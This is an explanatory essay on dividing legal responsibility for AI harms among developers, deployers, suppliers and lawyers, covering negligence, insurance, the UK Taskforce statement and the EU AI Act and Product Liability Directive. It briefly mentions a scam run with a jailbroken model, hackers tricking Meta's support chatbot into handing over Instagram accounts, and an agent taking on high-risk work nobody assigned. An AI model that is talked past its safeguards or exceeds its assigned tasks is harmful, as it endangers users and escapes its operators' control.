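# Who is responsible for AI safety: developers, deployers and their legal advisers

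## Developers, deployers and advisers: who they are and why responsibility is divided

Responsibility for AI safety includes both the duty to keep an artificial intelligence system from doing harm and the obligation to answer and pay for any harm it does. More than one organisation is usually involved. The *developer* builds or trains the AI model or the finished system. The *deployer* uses that system under its own authority, on customers, staff or the public, and may be the same firm as the developer. An *upstream supplier* provides a component, often a general-purpose model, to the company that makes the finished product. An *adviser* is an in-house or outside lawyer who counsels a developer or deployer. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever markets a system under its own name. Any of these parties may have been able to prevent a particular harm, so legislators,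 courts and the companies themselves have to decide how to divide the duty to prevent it and who pays if it occurs.

### From model to patient

Take software that helps a hospital read scans. One company trains a general-purpose model on text and images. A second, usually much smaller, company adapts that model to radiology and sells the result as an application. The second company is the developer of the finished system, and the first is its upstream supplier. A hospital buys the application and becomes the deployer. One of its radiologists reviews a scan alongside the application's reading, and a patient then has surgery or goes home. The patient had no say in these arrangements and may not know that software was used.

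*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge of what could go wrong is divided along this chain. The paper calls the firm that adapts the model the "deployer" and the hospital a "user". The company that trains a model knows its limitations and how it tends to fail, but does not know how customers will use it. The firm that adapts the model often has less technical skill, but customises it for the setting where harm occurs. The hospital best understands how it will use the tool and what a mistake would mean, but may not know about failures that engineers further up the chain have already found.

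Their powers also differ. The model's developer can retrain it, add safeguards or hold back a release. The application company can choose another model, test the tool on real scans, change the threshold at which it flags a shadow as suspicious, and send out updates. The hospital can refuse to buy the tool, run its own trial or require a second reader. The radiologist can overrule individual readings, while the patient has no control over any of these decisions. The lifecycle diagram in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), which draws on a system from the COVID-19 pandemic, includes a stage for adapting a model to new local data. This stage matters to hospitals because a tool that did well on one population's scans may do worse on another's.

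Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the parties often don't tell one another about risks: firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when several firms' components are combined. The third problem is the hardest to fix. Disclosure rules would help with commercial secrecy, but no supplier can disclose in advance a fault that first appears when the components run together in a particular hospital.

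Legal advisers cannot retrain a model or change a threshold, but they draft the contracts, help decide what an incident report contains and who sees it, and in many companies have to approve a launch. They can also bring an investigation under *legal privilege*, the right to keep communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice out of court and away from regulators. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how this affects cybersecurity. Insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of a breach, and those lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because an opponent could use the record in litigation. The insurers then cannot learn from their own claims which safeguards work, so advice that is sound for the client may leave everyone else less able to prevent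 the next breach.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the application misses a tumour, the radiologist accepts its reading, and the patient dies. The question of who was responsible has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did much to separate in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). *Causal* responsibility belongs to everyone whose act or omission contributed to the death. *Role* responsibility belongs to those whose job was to prevent it. *Moral* responsibility concerns blame, and depends on what a person knew or should have known and could have done. *Legal* responsibility determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty. The same party need not have all four. A hospital may owe compensation even if its managers did everything anyone could reasonably ask, and the maker of the underlying model may have contributed to the death without owing anyone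 anything.

When many people contribute a little to a harm, blame can be hard to place. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. The problem has two versions. Sometimes a culprit exists but outsiders cannot find out who it was, and better records help with that. In other cases every participant made a defensible decision with the information they had, but together those decisions led to a dangerous product. Then no individual is to blame, however good the records, and somebody has to assign responsibility in advance. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but recognise the upstream firms' share, according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

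When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that the human operator of an automated system may instead protect the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame. This problem can arise wherever a person supervises software. *AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023) asks who should compensate a job applicant after an AI tool supervised by a human resources officer discriminates, the developer, the company that bought the tool, or the officer. Similarly, a radiologist with a long queue of scans and a tool that is nearly always right will tend to agree with the tool. If the hospital set the length of the queue and the vendor chose not to display the tool's uncertainty, we can learn little from the radiologist's signature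 about who could have prevented an error. Operators can be at fault, for instance when they ignore a plain warning, but their responsibility depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to step in.

Legislators can shift responsibility away from the operator. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead.

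Trust adds a further complication because people use the word for two different things. *Trust* is the attitude of a person who relies on a system or organisation, while *trustworthiness* is that system or organisation's competence, reliability and honesty about its limits. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. A radiologist can let errors through by trusting a poor tool, or discard correct findings by distrusting a good one. Developers hold much of the evidence about whether their tools are trustworthy, but they are several steps away from the patients who have to trust those tools.

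### The liability rules

*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The person who sues must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and thereby caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. Claims against AI developers can fail on the standard of care. An essay in Noema argues that a developer is liable, under the law that broadly applies in the United States, only if it omitted well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A company that did the usual safety training and testing would probably not be liable for a scam run with a "jailbroken" model (one whose safeguards the scammer had got around), even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. If that is right, negligence law gives developers much less reason to exceed the industry's usual precautions than to match them.

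*Strict liability* applies without proof of carelessness. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists the main American forms. Commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, as is anyone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity for its foreseeable harms. Employers are also strictly liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, and courts could plausibly extend this doctrine to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

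Two more rules apply when several parties are at fault. Say a court awards the patient's family 1,000 and finds the application company 60% at fault and the hospital 40%. Under *joint and several liability*, the family can collect the whole 1,000 from the hospital, which then has to recover 600 from the company. Under *proportional liability*, the hospital owes only 400. If the company has gone bankrupt, its unpaid 600 is the hospital's loss under joint and several liability and the family's under proportional liability.

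The fullest recent attempt to apply such rules to AI is a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges backed by the Ministry of Justice, published it on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but it carries some weight because very few AI liability cases have come to court and judges and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat on the Taskforce's expert group. The Taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with harm from AI without a special regime. Because an AI system is not a legal person, liability must fall on a person or company. For the same reason, nobody can be vicariously liable for the system itself, as an employer is for an employee,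 which rules out in England the extension that American courts might make.

One of the Taskforce's examples is an AI tool that reads medical scans, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* considers who owes a duty of care when such a tool is used. The radiologist owes the patient a duty whether or not they use software. The application's developer may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to spot them and that they would cause harm. It is more likely to have taken on such a duty if it has been sending out safety updates, but the firm points out that withholding an update also brings legal risks. The developer of the general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. A National Health Service hospital trust is in the worst position because it cannot delegate its duty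 to keep patients safe. It may be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

The developer's responsibility also comes into question when criminals misuse a model and when a model acts autonomously. The Taskforce was lenient about criminal misuse, comparing the developer to a manufacturer of knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model may do far wider damage than misuse of a knife. *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Freshfields, 2026) reports that the Taskforce took a strict view of autonomous action, thinking it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for the resulting harm unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, concludes that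 the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

Strict product liability plays a small part in the English scheme because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only inside a physical product, a limit the Law Commission is reviewing. Proof may be the larger obstacle for victims. They normally have to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which can be impossible when the system is opaque. Judges may draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, so a lawyer who advises a client to write little down risks such an inference. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords instead accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk of injury, but courts have so far confined that approach to personal injury.

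### How contracts and insurance move the cost

Contracts allocate most of the responsibility within the supply chain, usually through an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Large vendors give few of them. Shoosmiths, in *New tech, old law*, observes that AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens downstream, beyond basic protection such as indemnities for intellectual property claims. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that standard vendor terms cap liability at twelve months of fees and contain no promise about performance, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. A firm in the position of the application company is in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", because its customers want guarantees that its own supplier will not give.

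A contract between a hospital and a vendor does not bind the patient, who is not a party to it. It settles how the hospital and vendor divide the cost of a patient's valid claim, but it cannot remove the claim. If the loss is 1,000 and the vendor's liability is capped at 50, the hospital that pays the patient gets only 50 back. *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (Clyde & Co, 2026) names negligence as the principal route for claims by people outside the contractual chain. An indemnity also depends on the vendor's ability to pay, and Honigman's *AI insurance gap* warns that a vendor may promise to cover a loss for which it has no insurance.

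Insurance spreads the cost across everyone who pays premiums, but insurers have begun to withdraw some cover. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses from ISO, a body that drafts policy wording for American insurers. Under the broadest clause, general liability policies do not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. In July 2026 a lawyer who acts in insurance disputes told Jergler that insurers were filing to use the clauses, but that nobody knew how widely they would adopt them. By September, Rosanes (2026) had reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that businesses using generative AI in any workflow might have a gap in their cover that their brokers had not noticed.

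Brokers, who have a financial interest in selling cover, object to sweeping AI exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes Nick Studer, head of the broker Marsh's risk business, as saying that AI will be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. That seems right for the hospital. If a tired radiologist accepts a wrong reading and the patient dies, lawyers could argue for years over whether the death "arose out of" the software.

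Commentators disagree about whether insurance also makes AI safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* argues that AI firms will develop clearer safety standards if insurers otherwise refuse to cover the technology. Schwarcz and Wolff expect little improvement, based on two decades of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks. They judged clients by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security did not pay less. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as driverless car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to price. For most other AI systems their account is more persuasive, at least until companies have to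 report incidents. Clyde & Co also warns that an insurer could face many claims at once, since one faulty model may serve thousands of businesses.

### The economics of accidents

Economists judge liability rules by the behaviour they produce. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and should look for the party who can avoid accidents most cheaply. Steven Shavell, in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980), worked out mathematically how much care people take under different rules.

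Suppose that a failure of the scan reader does harm of 1,000, and that the developer and the deployer can both take care to avoid it. The developer's care, such as more testing, costs 15. The deployer's care, perhaps paying a second reader, costs 12. The last column repeats the calculation for a deployer whose care costs 20.

| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total | Total if deployer's care costs 20 |
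|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 5% | 50 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| Deployer only | 6% | 60 | 12 | 72 | 80 |
| Both | 2% | 20 | 27 | 47 | 55 |

The total cost is lowest, at 47, when both the developer and the deployer take care. If only the deployer is liable, the developer saves 15 by taking no care and pays nothing for any harm that results. The deployer then takes care alone, because that costs it 72 rather than 100. The total cost is therefore 72, which is 25 more than if both had taken care.

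If the developer and deployer each bear half of the harm, the developer will spend 15 to cut its expected share from 30 to 10 when the deployer is careful, and the deployer will spend 12 to cut its share from 25 to 10 when the developer is careful. The total of their spending and the expected harm falls to 47.

This result depends on the numbers. If the deployer's care costs 20, joint care is still best, with a total cost of 55 against 65 when only the developer takes care. But a deployer that bears half the harm pays 30 if it is careful (20 for the care and 10 for its share of the harm) and 25 if it is not, so it does not take care. Its care would prevent 30 of expected harm but save the deployer only 15. Anyone who shares a loss has this problem, because they bear the full cost of their own precautions but get only part of the benefit.

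A rule that makes a careless party pay in full restores the incentive to take care. The careless deployer would then face a cost of 50 instead of 25, so spending 30 on care becomes the better choice. The developer has the same reason to be careful. But the rule is hard for courts to apply, because they have to know what proper care would have been and whether each party took it. With a new technology, they will tend to look to what the rest of the industry does.

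The same arithmetic is an argument against caps on liability. If shares are again equal and the deployer's care costs 12, but the developer can lose at most 200, because a contract says so or because it has no more money, then care costs the developer 19 (15 for the precaution and 4 in expected payments), while carelessness costs it 12. The developer therefore stops taking care, the deployer takes care alone and bears the other 800 of any loss, and the total expected cost returns to 72.

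Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) suggests that if bargaining were easy, the two firms would reach the cheapest arrangement even under a rule that put the whole loss on the deployer. The developer's care would lower the deployer's expected cost from 72 to 32, so the deployer would pay up to 40 for a precaution that costs the developer 15, and any price in between would leave both better off. For this to work, both must know the probabilities, the deployer must be able to check that the developer did the testing, and the negotiation must cost less than the 25 it saves. AI customers can seldom see how a vendor trained or tested its model, and many buy on standard terms. If the vendor has a thousand customers, each would also prefer that another pay for the improvement. If neither firm were liable to the patient, they would have nothing to negotiate about, unless patients could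 somehow band together and pay for the testing themselves.

### Advisers as gatekeepers

Reinier Kraakman's "Gatekeepers" (1986) set out when the law should hold an adviser liable for a client's wrong. A gatekeeper is someone who can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor can by declining to certify false accounts. Kraakman thought liability made sense under four conditions: ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers; gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to refuse; they can reliably prevent the wrong, whatever the client wants and whoever else the client might hire; and they can detect it at a reasonable cost.

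John Coffee discussed the second condition in *Gatekeepers* (2006), written after the energy company Enron collapsed. A professional with many clients should value their reputation more than any one client's fees. Coffee explained that this restraint had weakened among auditors because they had come to earn so much from consulting for the firms they audited, and because they faced less threat of lawsuits.

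Lawyers who advise AI companies meet these conditions unevenly. In-house lawyers have a single client, who is also their employer, so the reputational check is weak and the case for some outside pressure is stronger. But a company does not generally need a lawyer's signature to release a chatbot, and it can ignore the advice or ask someone else. The lawyer may also be unable to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The main objection to liability is that clients would confide less in a lawyer who might have to answer for them, and the lawyer would then lose the chance to talk them out of harmful decisions. Under a compromise that American regulators adopted after Enron, lawyers who practise before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must report evidence of a serious violation upwards inside the company, if necessary to the board, but need not tell outsiders. For AI, the argument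 for holding a lawyer responsible seems strongest where the lawyer knew of the danger and drafted or approved a document that hid it.

### What companies disclose: the study of 1,901 incidents

Companies registered with the SEC must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and lawyers commonly draft or review the text. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had mentioned the risks of their AI systems before and after those systems did harm. It compared 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, drawn from three public databases, with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Each harmful event or continuing episode counted as one incident. Most incidents dropped out because no company involved files with the SEC. The researchers had filings from both before and after the incident in 1,901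 cases.

The researchers coded the roles using the definitions in the EU's AI Act. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident record and the articles it cited, and identified who had provided the system and who had deployed it, without relying on the databases' own labels. One company could be both. When hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts in April 2026, one database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, but the researchers counted only Meta, as both provider and deployer. A second model recoded a sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.86 to 0.92 on providers and 0.66 to 0.84 on deployers, so deployers were harder to identify than providers. The main analysis left out upstream suppliers, but including them added 53 incidents and barely changed the results.

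In 950 incidents, half of the total, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. A company had disclosed it both before and after in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in 7. Companies disclosed the risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but behind only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company had disclosed the risk in advance in 58% of incidents where it provided the system, 38% where it both provided and deployed it, and 24% where it only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Some of the gap may also come from which companies fill each role. Eight companies account for 87% of the disclosed incidents, and Tesla, which has warned about crashes with driver assistance for years, had disclosed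 the risk before 93% of its own incidents.

Risk disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the company's disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies do not seem to be learning from their own accidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. In 245 of the 383 cases where a company did disclose the risk behind a safety failure, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim.

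The true picture is probably worse, because the researchers matched filings to incidents by type of risk, so even a sentence as vague as "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as disclosure. The sample also excludes OpenAI, which did not file with the SEC but had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. However, failing to disclose a risk does not prove a breach, because an incident that seriously harmed someone may still be trivial for investors in a company of Alphabet's size.

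The lawyers who draft these filings also have a legal reason to say little. Private investors cannot sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still enforce the duty to disclose. A company is more likely to face legal action if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. The SEC has settled charges of that kind with Facebook, Pearson and the former Yahoo.

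## The European Union's rules: duties by role and liability for defective AI

Two European Union laws, both adopted in 2024, assign responsibility for AI safety. The AI Act gives each party in the supply chain safety duties and lets authorities fine those who neglect them, but it gives injured people no claim for compensation. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective products, which now include software, even if the manufacturers were not careless. A company that makes a big enough change to someone else's AI system takes on a maker's responsibilities under both laws.

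### Who has to do what under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that must already pass an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices must. Others are intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A provider can decide that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but a national authority can overrule that decision. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a lot therefore depends on how well the provider documented its reasons.

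| Party | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check the training data; write technical documentation and instructions; build in logging and human oversight; complete a conformity assessment; monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; check any input data it controls; monitor the system; keep logs for at least six months; suspend use and warn the provider if the system becomes dangerous | December 2027 or August 2028 |
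| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above; test the model adversarially; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack | August 2025 |

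A *conformity assessment* is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider carries out this check itself for most Annex III systems. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk at the scale of the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the split in duties between providers and deployers mainly by what each controls. Only the deployer can decide who uses a system and with what human checks. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that allows its radiologists a minute per scan would struggle to show it had met this duty.

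Breaching any of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies that break the high-risk rules, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and many systems that a company builds on its own model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. If an employer buys a recruiting tool from a company that built it on its own model, the AI Office may supervise the seller while a national authority supervises the employer.

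### Article 25: how a deployer becomes a provider

These roles are not fixed. In the current text of the law, which the Commission publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does one of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. Here the parties may agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
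2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is *substantial* if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos, the retailer has probably become a provider. The retailer's status is much less clear if the department only changes the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu, or retrains the tool on last year's applications. It depends on which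 changes the vendor anticipated in its assessment. If the vendor drafted the assessment narrowly, customers may become providers by making adjustments that a broader one would have covered, so they have good reason to ask which changes it covers.

Repurposing needs no technical change. A company that uses a chatbot to filter CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it only wrote a prompt. But if university teachers use the same chatbot to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the exams by hand, Schnurr finds it hard to tell whether they have become providers too. A low threshold would turn a great many organisations that think of themselves as users into providers. Agents add another difficulty, because one with access to a company's records might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

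Once a new provider takes over, the original one stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, added this list and made refusal to cooperate punishable. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, had reported the second change from the European Parliament in March. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one, which the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can do with a sentence in its terms of use.

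Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. That exception is awkward because developers of open models may not know who has downloaded them.

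The Act does not specify what such an agreement must contain, although the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes supply chains where an agreement would be hard to reach. A company that rents a model through a cloud platform has a contract with the platform but perhaps none with the model's developer. An agent may consult a search engine without the search company knowing that it has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may stay out of fields such as medicine if they fear open-ended requests. Apple and Microsoft, which would receive many of those requests, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Still, the worry is reasonable where a supplier earns little from a customer that needs a lot of help.

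### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

To *fine-tune* a model is to train it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. A firm that does this can become the provider of a new general-purpose model, which is separate from becoming the provider of a high-risk system. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the firm becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the threshold in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also uses, this applies if the further training takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

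Few deployers that modify a model will come close to the threshold, which is a third of the computation used to train the original. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10^24. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of patient notes uses about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Even a firm that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

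The computing threshold protects small firms from duties they could not reasonably perform, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger because a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or make it worse at an important task. The Act addresses this risk through its rules on high-risk systems, so a hospital whose fine-tuning falls far below the threshold for a model provider may still become a system provider under Article 25.

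### The Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially falls outside the directive, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

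An injured person can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component, which could be the developer of the underlying model. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* adds that if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Distributors and online marketplaces are liable only in limited circumstances, mainly when they fail to identify anyone further up the supply chain. An organisation that only uses a product is not liable under the directive.

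A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider its intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and any ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A sentence in the terms of use that releases a developer from the AI Act duty to help a new provider will therefore not necessarily protect the developer from a patient's claim.

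Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and even to compile new documents from its data. The directive gives some protection to trade secrets and legal privilege. If a company withholds evidence that it must disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep their advice separate from engineers' test results. The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, for example by lacking a legally required logging function, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It will presume causation if the defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred.

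The most useful presumption for people harmed by AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

When several parties are liable, they are jointly and severally liable to the victim, and no contract can change that. However, a manufacturer that integrates a small company's software can agree by contract not to recover the compensation from that company. This helps start-ups sell to large firms, but it also gives the start-ups less financial reason to be careful.

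Manufacturers have several defences. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence is weaker for software because it does not cover defects caused by updates or machine learning within the manufacturer's control, or by a failure to supply necessary security updates. Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product. If researchers publish a flaw in 2028, a developer that is still updating its 2027 model cannot rely on what people knew at launch.

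The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover property that the owner uses only for work. Individuals also cannot claim under it for purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination alone. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool must therefore rely on other laws, even though the AI Act treats that tool as high-risk.

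### A worked example: the triage tool

Suppose that in 2029, when all these rules apply, a vendor sells a tool, built on a large developer's general-purpose model, that ranks adults in emergency departments by urgency. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk and the vendor is its provider. One hospital wants to use the tool for children too, so it fine-tunes the tool on its own records without consulting the vendor and uses it for every patient. A six-year-old arrives with sepsis, the tool places the child near the bottom of the queue, and the delay causes permanent organ damage.

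The vendor's conformity assessment covered only adults, so the hospital has very probably made a substantial modification. That makes it the provider of its own version, and it should have carried out a new assessment before using the tool on children. As Schnurr notes, EU product guidance would have let it reuse the vendor's tests for anything that had not changed. The hospital is also still a deployer and needed a nurse with the authority to overrule the ranking. The vendor is no longer the provider of this version, but it must disclose the tool's known failure modes on request. Its terms of use do not exempt it from this duty, because that exception concerns systems that become high-risk and this tool was high-risk from the start. The hospital also needs a written agreement with the model's developer, with which it has never dealt. Article 25 leaves open whether the hospital can rely on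 the vendor's agreement instead.

On compensation, the directive makes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service liable as a manufacturer. A public hospital probably cannot object that it is not a business, since the directive covers products made for a publicly funded service. The vendor will argue that its tool was sound and that the defect arose from changes outside its control. Merely offering a fine-tuning feature would probably not count as consent to the hospital's changes. The hospital will try to show that the error came from a part it had not changed. If the model misread a temperature, for instance, the developer may be liable too, unless the developer can show that the fault lay in the tool's design.

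The family does not have to settle this dispute first. It can ask the court to order disclosure of the logs, the fine-tuning data and any test results for children. If the hospital never built the required logging into its version, the court will presume a defect. The family must also show that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage, but if the tool's complexity makes the causal link too hard to prove, it need only show that the defect was a likely cause. On these facts the hospital would probably pay most or all of the compensation, and a regulator could also fine it if national law allows fines against public bodies. That seems right, since the hospital chose to use the tool on children and was able to test it on them first.

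An injured patient is in a worse position if the hospital changed nothing. Suppose the hospital used the tool only on adults but entered hour-old blood pressure readings when the instructions required fresh ones, and a patient was harmed. The tool is not defective and the hospital is not a manufacturer, so the patient has to sue for negligence under national law, without the directive's presumptions.

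The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for such cases. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved a relevant breach, such as feeding the system unsuitable data, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that it did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The directive would also have helped victims of discrimination wherever national law gave them a claim. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans will therefore find it easier to prove a case against the company that made a dangerous AI system than against an organisation that misused a sound one.

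### The Digital Omnibus and the argument over delay

The example is set in 2029 because none of the high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days earlier. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties of general-purpose model providers stayed in force, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause.

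The case for relief was that companies could not yet know how to comply. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities made the burden heavier than legislators had expected. It would have been heaviest for small companies, which cannot pay lawyers to guess what a missing standard will require. The same concern led legislators to soften the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support the development of "AI literacy", but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

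European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, attacked the Commission's wider digital package in November 2025 as a rollback of people's protections. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* was milder. It favoured simpler rules with clear responsibilities but argued that simplification should not mean deregulation.

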